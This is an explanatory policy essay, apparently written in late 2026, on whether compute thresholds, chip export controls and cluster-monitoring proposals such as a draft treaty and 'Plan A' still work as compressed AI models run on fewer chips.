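Critics questioned thresholds long before December 2026. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, published an essay against them in 2024, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the case against them for policymakers. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs can raise capability without more training compute. Hooker's examples include Llama-3 8B outperforming Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforming BLOOM 176B. Risk also depends on a model's training data, safety measures and use as well as its capability. Developers may also be tempted to stay just below a fixed threshold.

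Those examples compare parameters, though training compute also depends on the amount of text, and they pair older large models with newer small ones. They are good evidence that a threshold will become outdated, but they don't show that the best model of a given year is likely to be small. Cohere also has a commercial interest in the rules, because it sells AI models. Still, the general warning has held up rather well. In 2024 Cohere said that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds. That was wrong for the EU threshold, which GPT-4 had passed the year before, but two years later most new Claude models are still below 10^26.

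Epoch AI, writing with staff from Google DeepMind, made three more specific objections, one of which is that some operations add much more capability than others. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built from it by adding less than 10% more compute, scored 77%. Longer reasoning at the time of use contributed to that gain, but the same amount of extra pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. Kaplan's data show a similar pattern across whole models. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 after pretraining, but scored lower on Anthropic's index (137 against 149). Ranking models by total training compute can therefore put a weaker model above a stronger one. The problem may partly correct itself, because developers were increasing reasoning training so quickly that Epoch AI expected it to make up most of the total, which would push more models over a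 threshold.

Epoch AI also objects that the usual count misses some uses of compute, such as training a teacher or a reward model, which scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, an omission that would matter only for a model already close to a threshold. But training a teacher can take over a thousand times as much compute as fine-tuning its student, as it did for DeepSeek, so leaving it out can completely change the result.

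The remaining objection is that search tools, programming environments and longer reasoning all make a model more capable after training, and a count of training operations doesn't include them. This seems to be less of a problem for the threshold than for the tests that follow it. Models on both sides of the threshold can use the same tools, and an evaluator can provide them during testing. But a model just below the threshold may still become more dangerous after release without further training.

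Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only has to find the models worth examining. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in autumn 2024, defends a two-stage system like Heim and Koessler's, in which only test results can lead to restrictions. It argues that without a first filter, every start-up would have to pay for expensive tests on models that almost certainly don't pose the dangers being tested for. Regulators could use the number of users instead, but they would learn it only after release. Epoch AI accepts much of this argument. It expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute, and thinks a threshold could still pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, even if it can't predict what they can do.

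This reply doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the tests. Transformer's argument relied on the observation that frontier models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That may still be true within each company, but Anthropic's disclosure shows that not all frontier models now exceed 10^26. There is still a case for a filter that is easy to apply, but much less reason to set it at 10^26.

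Epoch AI adds that policymakers could simply update the threshold from time to time if more efficient pretraining were the only change. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, argues that the threshold would fail whether or not governments updated it. If governments keep raising it, it covers only the largest companies, and smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities below it. If they leave it fixed, cheaper computing eventually brings much of the industry under regulation. The second prediction hasn't yet come true, since at least one leading developer has moved most of its new models below the fixed threshold or kept them there. The first is correct about what smaller companies will do, but whether that counts as a failure depends on what the threshold is for.

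### Missing a new capability or an old one

A threshold meant to give early warning fails when it misses a frontier model, because the model may have abilities that no earlier one had, and nobody is legally obliged to look for them before users get access. The developer may test the model anyway, but the public then depends on the company's own policy. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the 10^26 threshold has already missed models that were at the frontier when they came out, though perhaps not the strongest models of late 2026.

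Any fixed threshold will eventually miss small models that match the previous year's most capable ones, which is a different problem from missing the most capable models of the day. DeepSeek's R1, an early example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold, and scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, a month after the release of o1. In later work with Erben and Negele, Heim accepts such misses because they would use compute only to find the most advanced models of the day.

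Accepting them is reasonable only if society uses the time before a capability spreads. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require leading developers to share information about dangerous capabilities and assess what would happen once others had them. Companies could also use their stronger models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. This defence may not work in biology, where a somewhat weaker model could help design a toxic agent that even a better model can't find a cure for. It also works less well once a capability is good enough for an attacker's purpose, because further progress at the frontier then adds little to the defenders' advantage.

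These preparations depend on someone having examined the first model with the capability. If that model was above the threshold, regulators may have months to prepare before smaller developers catch up. Otherwise, the capability can spread before the law requires anyone to report it.

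## What do chip export controls still achieve when a model needs fewer chips to run?

Chip export controls can't stop someone in China or elsewhere from running a single copy of a compressed open-weight model, which needs only a few chips or a good desktop computer. They can still limit how many copies a company runs at once and how many experiments it does, and compression weakens that limit less than one might expect. But for years the American rules judged chips mostly by their arithmetic performance, although how well a chip runs a model usually depends on its memory.

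### Total processing performance

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which AI chips need an export licence mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The first controls, in October 2022, also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek later used the H800 for R1. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped that criterion and relied on TPP and a measure of a chip's performance relative to its area. A data-centre chip now needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips need one too. The A100 is over that threshold, with a TPP of 312 × 16, or 4,992.

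An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832

The chip does twice as much work at 8 bits, but its TPP score stays the same. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the score by quoting the chip's speed at a different precision. But a fixed limit allows more useful work as developers learn to manage with fewer bits. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 largely at 8 bits, which gets up to twice as many operations out of the same permitted chip. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits reduces the memory and bandwidth a model needs, neither of which TPP counts.

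### The H20 and the turn to memory

Nvidia designed the H20 for China under the 2023 rules. Its score of 2,368 was just below 2,400, the level at which a chip of its size would have needed a licence. Its memory was larger and faster than the H100's. The table applies the bandwidth formula to the dense 32-billion-parameter example at 4 bits per weight. The last column shows how many users can share a chip before 16-bit arithmetic starts to slow the chip down.

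| Chip | TPP | Memory | Bandwidth | Speed limit for one user, tokens per second | Users before arithmetic slows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 209 | 74 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 250 | 9 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 300 | 52 |

For a single user, the H20 can generate text about a fifth faster than the H100, despite having less than a sixth of its TPP, which is why critics of the 2023 rules called it a good inference chip. It loses this advantage when many users with short texts share it, because arithmetic speed then becomes the limit. It is also much slower at reading long prompts. During generation, however, longer contexts increase the amount of cached data the chip must read for each user, so memory bandwidth matters again. TPP alone is therefore most misleading as a basis for choosing a chip when there are few users or the texts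 are long.

The forum post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20. That is roughly right for arithmetic speed, but a single user would see a difference of only 20%.

American officials extended export controls to memory in two steps. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory beside the processor in most AI chips. These controls apply to memory sold separately, so they mainly affect Chinese companies that make their own processors. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how the administration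 reversed this policy three months later.

### What China could buy in December 2026

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, which include the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. Officials now review licence applications for these chips case by case, where previously they presumed they would refuse them. Whether a chip needs a licence still depends mostly on TPP, and the bandwidth limit affects only how officials treat the application.

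The conditions cap total sales of a chip to China, measured in TPP, at half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that no military user will get remote access. A buyer that rents out computing also can't share model weights trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

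| Chips or computing | American rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips above either ceiling, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation | Officials presume refusal |
| H200, MI325X and weaker controlled chips, shipped from the United States to China | Case-by-case review |
| The same chips, re-exported to China from another country | Officials presume refusal |
| Controlled chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Licence required; officials presume refusal |
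| Chips for an overseas data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence required since 19 November; case-by-case review |

Few H200s reached China at first. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal". China also had its own import licences. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the American licences were thought to allow ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 H200s each, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

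Deliveries then rose sharply and stopped. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 H200s. The H200 is legal to sell with a licence. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason for the halt and didn't say whether it was permanent.

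Congress may tighten the rules further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of both houses have agreed to attach a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class sales to the annual defence bill. The ban was not yet law in early December, and it would still leave H200 sales open to case-by-case review.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November, a Chinese company could rent chips that it couldn't buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing over a network isn't an export. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises BIS guidance from May confirming that the existing rules covered chips shipped to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.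 Those rules didn't stop an independent data centre in a third country from renting the same chips to a Chinese company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. A data centre needs a licence to supply Chinese companies with a "significant" amount of computing from controlled chips, unless the companies use it for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, in one data centre or in several linked to work as one. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

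At 15,832 points per chip, 758 H200s are enough to cross the threshold. At top speed on 16-bit numbers, that many chips could perform the 3 × 10^24 operations of Kimi K2's pretraining in 46 days, or in just under four months at a more realistic 40% of that speed. A run of 10^26 operations would take more than four years even at top speed. The threshold therefore blocks very large training runs but still allows one the size of Kimi K2's, which produced one of the best open-weight models of mid-2025. A company might also rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres.

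### One copy is beyond the controls

One copy of a strong open-weight model can run on a gaming card or a large desktop computer, and even the trillion-parameter example needs only four H200s at 4 bits. To prevent this, a government would have to control ordinary consumer computers and find individual chips among the many already abroad. Even that would come too late for the leading open-weight models, which companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek develop in China.

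The United States once planned to control model weights directly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export category for them, but it covered only unpublished weights. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November.

Even for chips, the controls depend on things that the rules can't check by themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three: what the buyer does with a chip after the sale, whether the chip moves on through a third country, and whether the buyer gets the same computing from the cloud or from many weaker chips. The November rule addresses cloud access, but it relies on data centres to investigate who owns their customers. A few missing chips matter little to a policy aimed at large clusters, but four are enough to run one private copy of a trillion-parameter model.

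### How many copies a stock of chips can run

Memory limits how many copies of a model can run at once, because each copy in use takes up some of it. Suppose a company uses eight H200s to run agents on the trillion-parameter example, and each agent has a working text of 100,000 tokens, which needs a 7 GB cache. The eight chips have 1,128 GB of memory, so after loading the weights at 4 bits they have room for 89 agents. For each new token, a chip with full memory has to read all 141 GB at 4.8 TB per second, so each agent can write at most about 34 tokens per second.

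At 16 bits, the weights take 2 TB and need 16 chips, which leaves room for only 36 agents. A large provider would do better to spread one copy of the weights over more chips, such as 64. The table shows the result for 758 chips, the number at which renting from one data centre first requires a licence, and for 100,000, the reported allowance for ByteDance or Tencent.

| Weights | Chips sharing one copy of the weights | Agents on 758 H200s | Agents on 100,000 H200s |
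|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16 | 1,700 | 225,000 |
| 4 bits | 8 | 8,400 | 1.1 million |
| 16 bits | 64 | 11,000 | 1.6 million |
| 4 bits | 64 | 13,000 | 1.9 million |

These are upper limits, since real systems need some memory for other purposes and spend time reading prompts. Quantization increases the number of agents fivefold in the small groups but only about 1.2-fold in groups of 64, because the caches in the larger groups fill most of the memory at either precision. Compressing the weights therefore helps someone with a handful of chips much more than it helps a company with a hundred thousand. A smaller cache would help the company more than compressed weights would. If the example model needed only as much cache per token as Kimi K3, the same chips could hold about two and a half times as many agents.

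Human users need less capacity than agents do because they use the model for only a small part of the day. If each person keeps the model busy for 15 minutes a day, 1.9 million places could serve roughly 180 million people, before allowing for busy hours. A company serving that many people has few chips left for other work, and research suffers first. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 H200s for about a month at 40% of their top speed.

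A company with a tenth as many chips can run roughly a tenth as many agents at any given precision. Compression lets both sides run more agents per chip, so the ratio between them stays about the same. But it weakens any limit on the absolute number of agents. If an attacker needs 10,000 agents to search a country's software for flaws, better model designs will eventually let a few hundred chips run them.

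### Learning from a rival's model

A developer with few chips can also reduce the computing power it needs for training by distilling another developer's model. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek was still training on the output of American models. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described such distillation by Chinese companies as deliberate and industrial in scale.

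China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek had already denied deliberately including OpenAI's answers. In response to its findings, Anthropic tightened its account checks and shared information with other developers and the authorities. Kratsios promised that the government would share what it knew with American companies.

The accusers compete with these companies and favour tighter chip controls, so their account calls for some caution. A count of exchanges also doesn't show how many were used in training or how much the resulting models improved. Still, the reported scale is large enough to matter, because DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples to turn existing small models into strong reasoners, a twentieth of the number of exchanges Anthropic reported.

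Export controls do little about distillation directly, since no chip crosses a border when a developer buys text from a model. BIS's conditions for the H200 restrict who may use the chips and who may receive weights trained on them, but not the training text. A developer that uses distillation still needs chips to pretrain a new large model, and needs as much hardware to serve it as if the model had been trained without distillation. So distillation can narrow the capability gap between models without narrowing the gap in how many copies each side can run.

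### Are Chinese developers short of chips?

Several Chinese developers have said that a shortage of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, and had never been money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American developers put enormous computing power into research on the next generation, while Alibaba used most of its own just to meet customers' demand. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April, it said that a shortage of high-end chips limited how much it could serve, and that it expected to cut the price once new Huawei systems arrived in quantity. These complaints concern how many users the companies can serve and how many experiments they can run, which is where the memory arithmetic would lead us to expect a shortage.

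The lag in capability is harder to interpret. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their lag of about four months behind the closed frontier roughly indicates China's position. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 139.6 on the capabilities index, a point below the score OpenAI's o1 had reached five months earlier. An early version of xAI's Grok 3 scored 138.0 with an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, almost 90 times as much as R1. The comparison favors R1 because it reasons at length before answering, but it still shows that a developer can come close to the frontier with a small fraction of the compute used in the largest training runs.

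A short Chinese lag behind American models could mean that the controls have failed, or that China would be level or ahead without them. Nobody can observe how China would have done with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. Distillation makes the controls' effect even harder to judge, because part of China's progress may depend on American models.

### The case for controls and the case against

Export controls make the most sense if the number of agents matters more than the quality of the best single model. A company that uses agents for research needs computing power in proportion to the work they do. Kaplan's view that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research also supports this argument. A developer with more chips still has an advantage when methods become more efficient, because it can adopt them too.

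The case against export controls is that they push competitors to manage without American chips. A company that can't buy more chips has a strong reason to develop mixtures of experts, low-bit training and small caches, and Chinese developers have published much of the leading work on all three. It also has a reason to buy domestic chips, and James reports that domestic suppliers had taken over much of the Chinese market by the time the H200 arrived. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) recounts that Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued for years that giving up China would harm the American technology industry. Huang had an obvious commercial interest, but if China no longer needed American chips, Washington would also lose the leverage it gets from withholding them.

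The argument about efficiency is limited because the controls can have caused only part of China's progress. Companies with plenty of chips also want cheaper inference, and American developers have made their models much cheaper without being under an embargo. The argument about domestic chips is stronger, because controls on finished chips can't prevent China from making its own. The controls on high-bandwidth memory may therefore matter more than the rules on the H200. A Chinese processor with fast memory could serve many agents even if its arithmetic performance were modest, but one with slow memory couldn't, however high its TPP.

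We would learn more from knowing how many good AI chips China can make, and with how much fast memory, than from another benchmark score. If Chinese production soon exceeds what Nvidia could have sold, refusing an H200 licence will change little. The burst of H200 deliveries this autumn offers another test. If chips were the main constraint, the companies that received them should be able to serve more users, offer lower prices or release stronger models in 2027 than similar companies that didn't. And if American developers block unauthorised distillation and the Chinese lag then grows, that would be the best evidence yet of how much Chinese models had relied on distilling American ones.

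## Can the use of AI be monitored when capable models run on small machines?

Monitoring can detect someone training a frontier model or running a thousand agents in one place, but it would not detect one person using a compressed open-weight model on their own server or desktop computer under any of the main proposals. What outsiders can see depends mostly on who owns the machine, and compression lets people move some of their AI use from a company's machines to their own.

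### Who can see what

| Where the model runs | Who the user is | How much computing | What the user asks | What compression changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer knows the account | The developer counts every token | The developer can read it | Little directly, but users have more alternatives |
| Rented cloud | The provider knows the paying customer, but not that customer's own users | The provider records chips and hours | The provider normally can't see it | The same model needs a smaller rental |
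| Organisation's own servers | The organisation knows | The organisation knows; outsiders may infer it for large sites | Only the organisation can see it | One server can replace several |
| Personal computer | Only the user knows | Only the user knows | Only the user knows | It makes running a strong model possible at all |

Developers already keep detailed records of how people use their services. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon document about their services. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, although some customers can arrange for it to keep none of their content. Google keeps such logs for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model as a ready-made service can keep much the same records, since every prompt passes through its machines.

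Even when a developer can read a dangerous conversation, it may not act on it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog essay from July 2026, describes a mass shooter who killed eight people in Canada that February. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier over scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided that the messages didn't show a credible or imminent plan. If the shooter had used an open-weight model on a home computer, no company would have seen the messages or had an account to ban.

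In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates twenty ways of governing AI while people use it, including identity checks, output filters and limits on each customer's usage. Fifteen of them rely on technology that commercial providers already run. But Ansari judged only thirteen of the twenty adequate against an unskilled user, three against a user with a state's resources, and none against a state that runs the model itself. These ratings are mostly Ansari's own judgements, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

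The ratings also leave out personal computers, where Ansari finds "no shared monitoring substrate at all". Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests. A cloud company can still put its own filter around such a model or close the customer's account, but no outsider can do either when the model runs on the user's own machine.

### What cloud providers could check and report

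Egan and Heim's proposal for customer checks would require cloud providers to find out who owns and controls each customer and what the customer wants the chips for. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and act when the total approached a legal limit, without looking at any code or data. Ansari, in his study of hardware, thinks such checks could work fairly soon, since providers already collect most of the information for billing. Coordinating across providers is harder, because each sees only its own customers. American export rules already require some such checks for Chinese customers.

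A provider could also report unusually large workloads. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, applied to clusters with fast networking that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision. A threshold that high can reveal the largest training sites, but a company could run hundreds of thousands of agents without reaching it.

To report a workload, the provider has to know what kind it is. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. When training jobs are rare, even a classifier this accurate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs, 1,000 of which are AI training, and the classifier mislabels 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs. It would correctly flag 950 training jobs and wrongly flag 4,950 others.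 Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work, and recognising training jobs doesn't help detect whether someone is using a finished model to do harm.

### Mechanisms in chips

Governments could also have manufacturers build monitoring into the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how countries could check each other's AI development, points out that large-scale computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs so much physical equipment. The brief discusses tracking AI hardware and changing its design.

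Checking a chip's location is the monitoring method closest to being ready. Servers at known locations send the chip a coded message, and the delay before it replies sets a limit on how far away it can be, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check could show that a chip had left the country where its buyer said it would be, but not which model it was running.

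A tamper-resistant operation counter is much further off. The H100 already has counters, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years before enough chips have it. Off-switches also need more research. In one design, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance unless the authorities renew its digital licence.

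Counting operations would be a poor way to find individual misuse, even if the counters worked perfectly. A desktop computer running the trillion-parameter example at 75 tokens a second for a year would perform about 1.5 × 10^20 operations, less than 2% of the lowest training limit (10^22) in the strictest proposal below. Ansari cites Puri's warning that limits low enough to catch attacks with miniaturised AI would disrupt many ordinary academic and business uses.

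### A treaty that registers small clusters

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a draft treaty that goes much further than any existing law. The institute considers AI much smarter than humans a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts the development of more capable general AI but still lets people use existing models.

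| Limit | Rule in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on larger training runs | It is slightly below the compute of strong models in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, and leaves a margin for better algorithms |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on larger runs that modify a model from before the treaty | Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24, and many were open-weight |
| 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need approval and monitoring | Models below it had seemed harmless, and hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident |
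| 16 H100s' worth of computing power, or 1,280 GB of AI-chip memory | Larger clusters must be in registered sites open to inspection | Few individuals own $500,000 worth of chips |

The limit on clusters supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, running at half their top 8-bit speed, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An unregistered cluster could therefore complete a small run but would be impractical for a banned one. Scher and colleagues would prefer an even lower limit if governments could enforce it. They think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

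They write that the treaty could feasibly stop people from making large modifications to open-weight models already released, but not from running them. This seemed tolerable in August 2025 because they didn't think existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. It has since become harder to assume that released models pose little danger of other kinds. By October 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks.

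Compression can let a model run on hardware that doesn't have to be registered. At 16 bits, the trillion-parameter example takes up 2 TB, so any cluster that holds it entirely in AI-chip memory exceeds the 1,280 GB limit and must be registered. At 4 bits, it takes up 500 GB and fits on a server with eight H200s, which has 1,128 GB of memory and only half the permitted computing power. The developer's 4-bit version of Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 TB, which is above the limit, but the 2.5-bit version is below it and runs on the same eight-chip server. Scher and colleagues meant the memory limit to prevent illegal training, so this doesn't defeat its purpose, but it does mean the register can't be used as a list of everyone who runs a powerful model.

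Better algorithms are a greater threat to the treaty than compression. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that pace, a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would need only 10^22 FLOP after about five years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for leading models, the same drop would take just over three years, though progress may be slower in small training runs. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. According to the draft, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous without such a ban, and governments probably could not monitor them and would be wrong to try.

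### The premise of Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published the scenario *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan also depends on a deal between the United States and China, but companies would continue to train more capable models under a shared ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the two countries would enforce the deal. They would trace existing chips through sales records, move them to data centres that each side can audit, and inspect the factories that make new ones. The forecasters estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

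The plan would require companies to publish their training methods, so that no single company or country gained a runaway lead. According to backslashN, the planners consider this safe because auditors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit those methods. But backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure undermines this premise. If most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller clusters can do more than the planners assumed, and published methods would help their owners too. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. Another reader concluded that a secret project would be easier than expected, so the two countries couldn't hold progress back for as long.

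Training at today's frontier still seems to require a site large enough to detect, but with less room for error. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 12,000 H100s for 100 days. That is just above the size of site they think intelligence agencies can probably locate. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 1,200 chips, and they are unsure whether agencies could locate a site that small. At the sixfold annual rate of improvement, a run of that size could match today's 10^26 run in about 15 months. Monitors under Plan A could also use sales records, so they might still find a site that is hard to see from outside. Developers may eventually be able to spread training over many small sites, though Astral Codex Ten puts the largest success so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

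The plan's supporters accept that it has a time limit. Astral Codex Ten writes that the deal becomes impossible once someone can train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns, because either country could hide a few such machines. The forecasters expect the missing 1.5% of chips to take more than a decade to produce a decisive military advantage, but Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to expect less time.

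### Checking how developers divide their compute

A developer can use a registered data centre to serve customers, test safeguards or train a stronger model. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that frontier companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to each purpose and that outside auditors check the figures. Auditors would have to confirm that the machines they can see are doing what the company reports, and that the company has no others. The second task is the weak point, because a company could do forbidden work on machines the auditors don't know about.

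With reliable figures, governments could limit how fast companies develop stronger models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests, as an example, requiring a company to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results of its safety research, which would discourage it from passing off other work as safety.

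Compression weakens such a limit slightly, because the remaining 5% can run more research agents when each needs less hardware. For a company with large clusters, going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights adds only about a fifth to the number of agents. More efficient model designs add more, so auditors would need to measure what the models can do as well as how much compute they use. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also objects to relying on totals, and predicts that rival states will need to verify more than a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference. The working paper outlines equipment that could be added to existing data centres and would keep confidential data inside them, provided the site is physically secure.

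### One server, a thousand agents and a student

The table shows what each proposal would reveal in three cases. The first is a server with eight H200s running the 4-bit trillion-parameter example. The second is one operator running a thousand agents, which need at least 54 H200s because each has a working text of 100,000 tokens. The third is a training run for a distilled student like the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned with about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

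| Proposal | One copy on one server | A thousand agents | Training the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Identity only, if the user rents the server and checks start at that size | Identity and amount of computing, if the operator rents the chips | Same as for one copy |
| Reports of large workloads, at the level in Executive Order 14110 | Nothing | Nothing; the cluster is almost 2,000 times too small | Nothing |
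| Mechanisms in chips | Perhaps the server's location | Location and perhaps the number of operations | Perhaps the number of operations, but the total is below every proposed limit |
| Registration above 16 H100s | Nothing | The cluster, and that it is running a model | Nothing; the run fits on one server and is below 10^22 FLOP |
| Verified compute disclosures | Nothing | Nothing, unless a frontier company runs the agents | Nothing, unless a frontier company trains the student |

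At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, the fine-tuning would take about three days on eight H100s. A developer that pretrained its student from scratch would be much easier to catch. The student in the earlier legal example, which used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed the threshold for the draft treaty's outright ban. If the teacher is a closed model, its developer can notice, as Anthropic did, that a customer is collecting millions of answers, but the student's developer can generate the answers privately if the teacher is open-weight.

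If a thousand people each ran one copy of a model on their own machine, the total amount of AI use might be the same as if one cluster ran them all, but there would be no cluster to register, and each person would be as hard to notice as if they were the only one. Monitoring large clusters can therefore remain useful for frontier training and mass deployment, which need many chips together, while missing someone who wants a model's help with one fraud or one weapon.

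Monitoring large clusters can still help indirectly with individual misuse, by showing governments which companies' models to examine before open-weight developers catch up. Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability, knowing where the large clusters are does not reveal who is using that model.

### Privacy and cost

The least intrusive proposals, such as registering data centres or recording the size of training runs, concern companies and affect few people. Checking for misuse means examining individual conversations, and Ansari thinks the legal rules for this kind of monitoring are far less developed than the technology. Secure areas inside chips may eventually let a company prove facts about a workload without revealing its data, but according to his April study, they didn't yet work across the many chips that a frontier training run needs.

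Astral Codex Ten argues that Plan A's chip rules resemble those for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but leave most other people alone. The blog, which supports the plan, makes a rough guess that the rules would raise AI chip prices by a few percent and put the chip industry among the most heavily regulated 5% of American industries. It also says that the Trump administration had already introduced several stricter checks in January, but those applied only to sales of certain chips to China.

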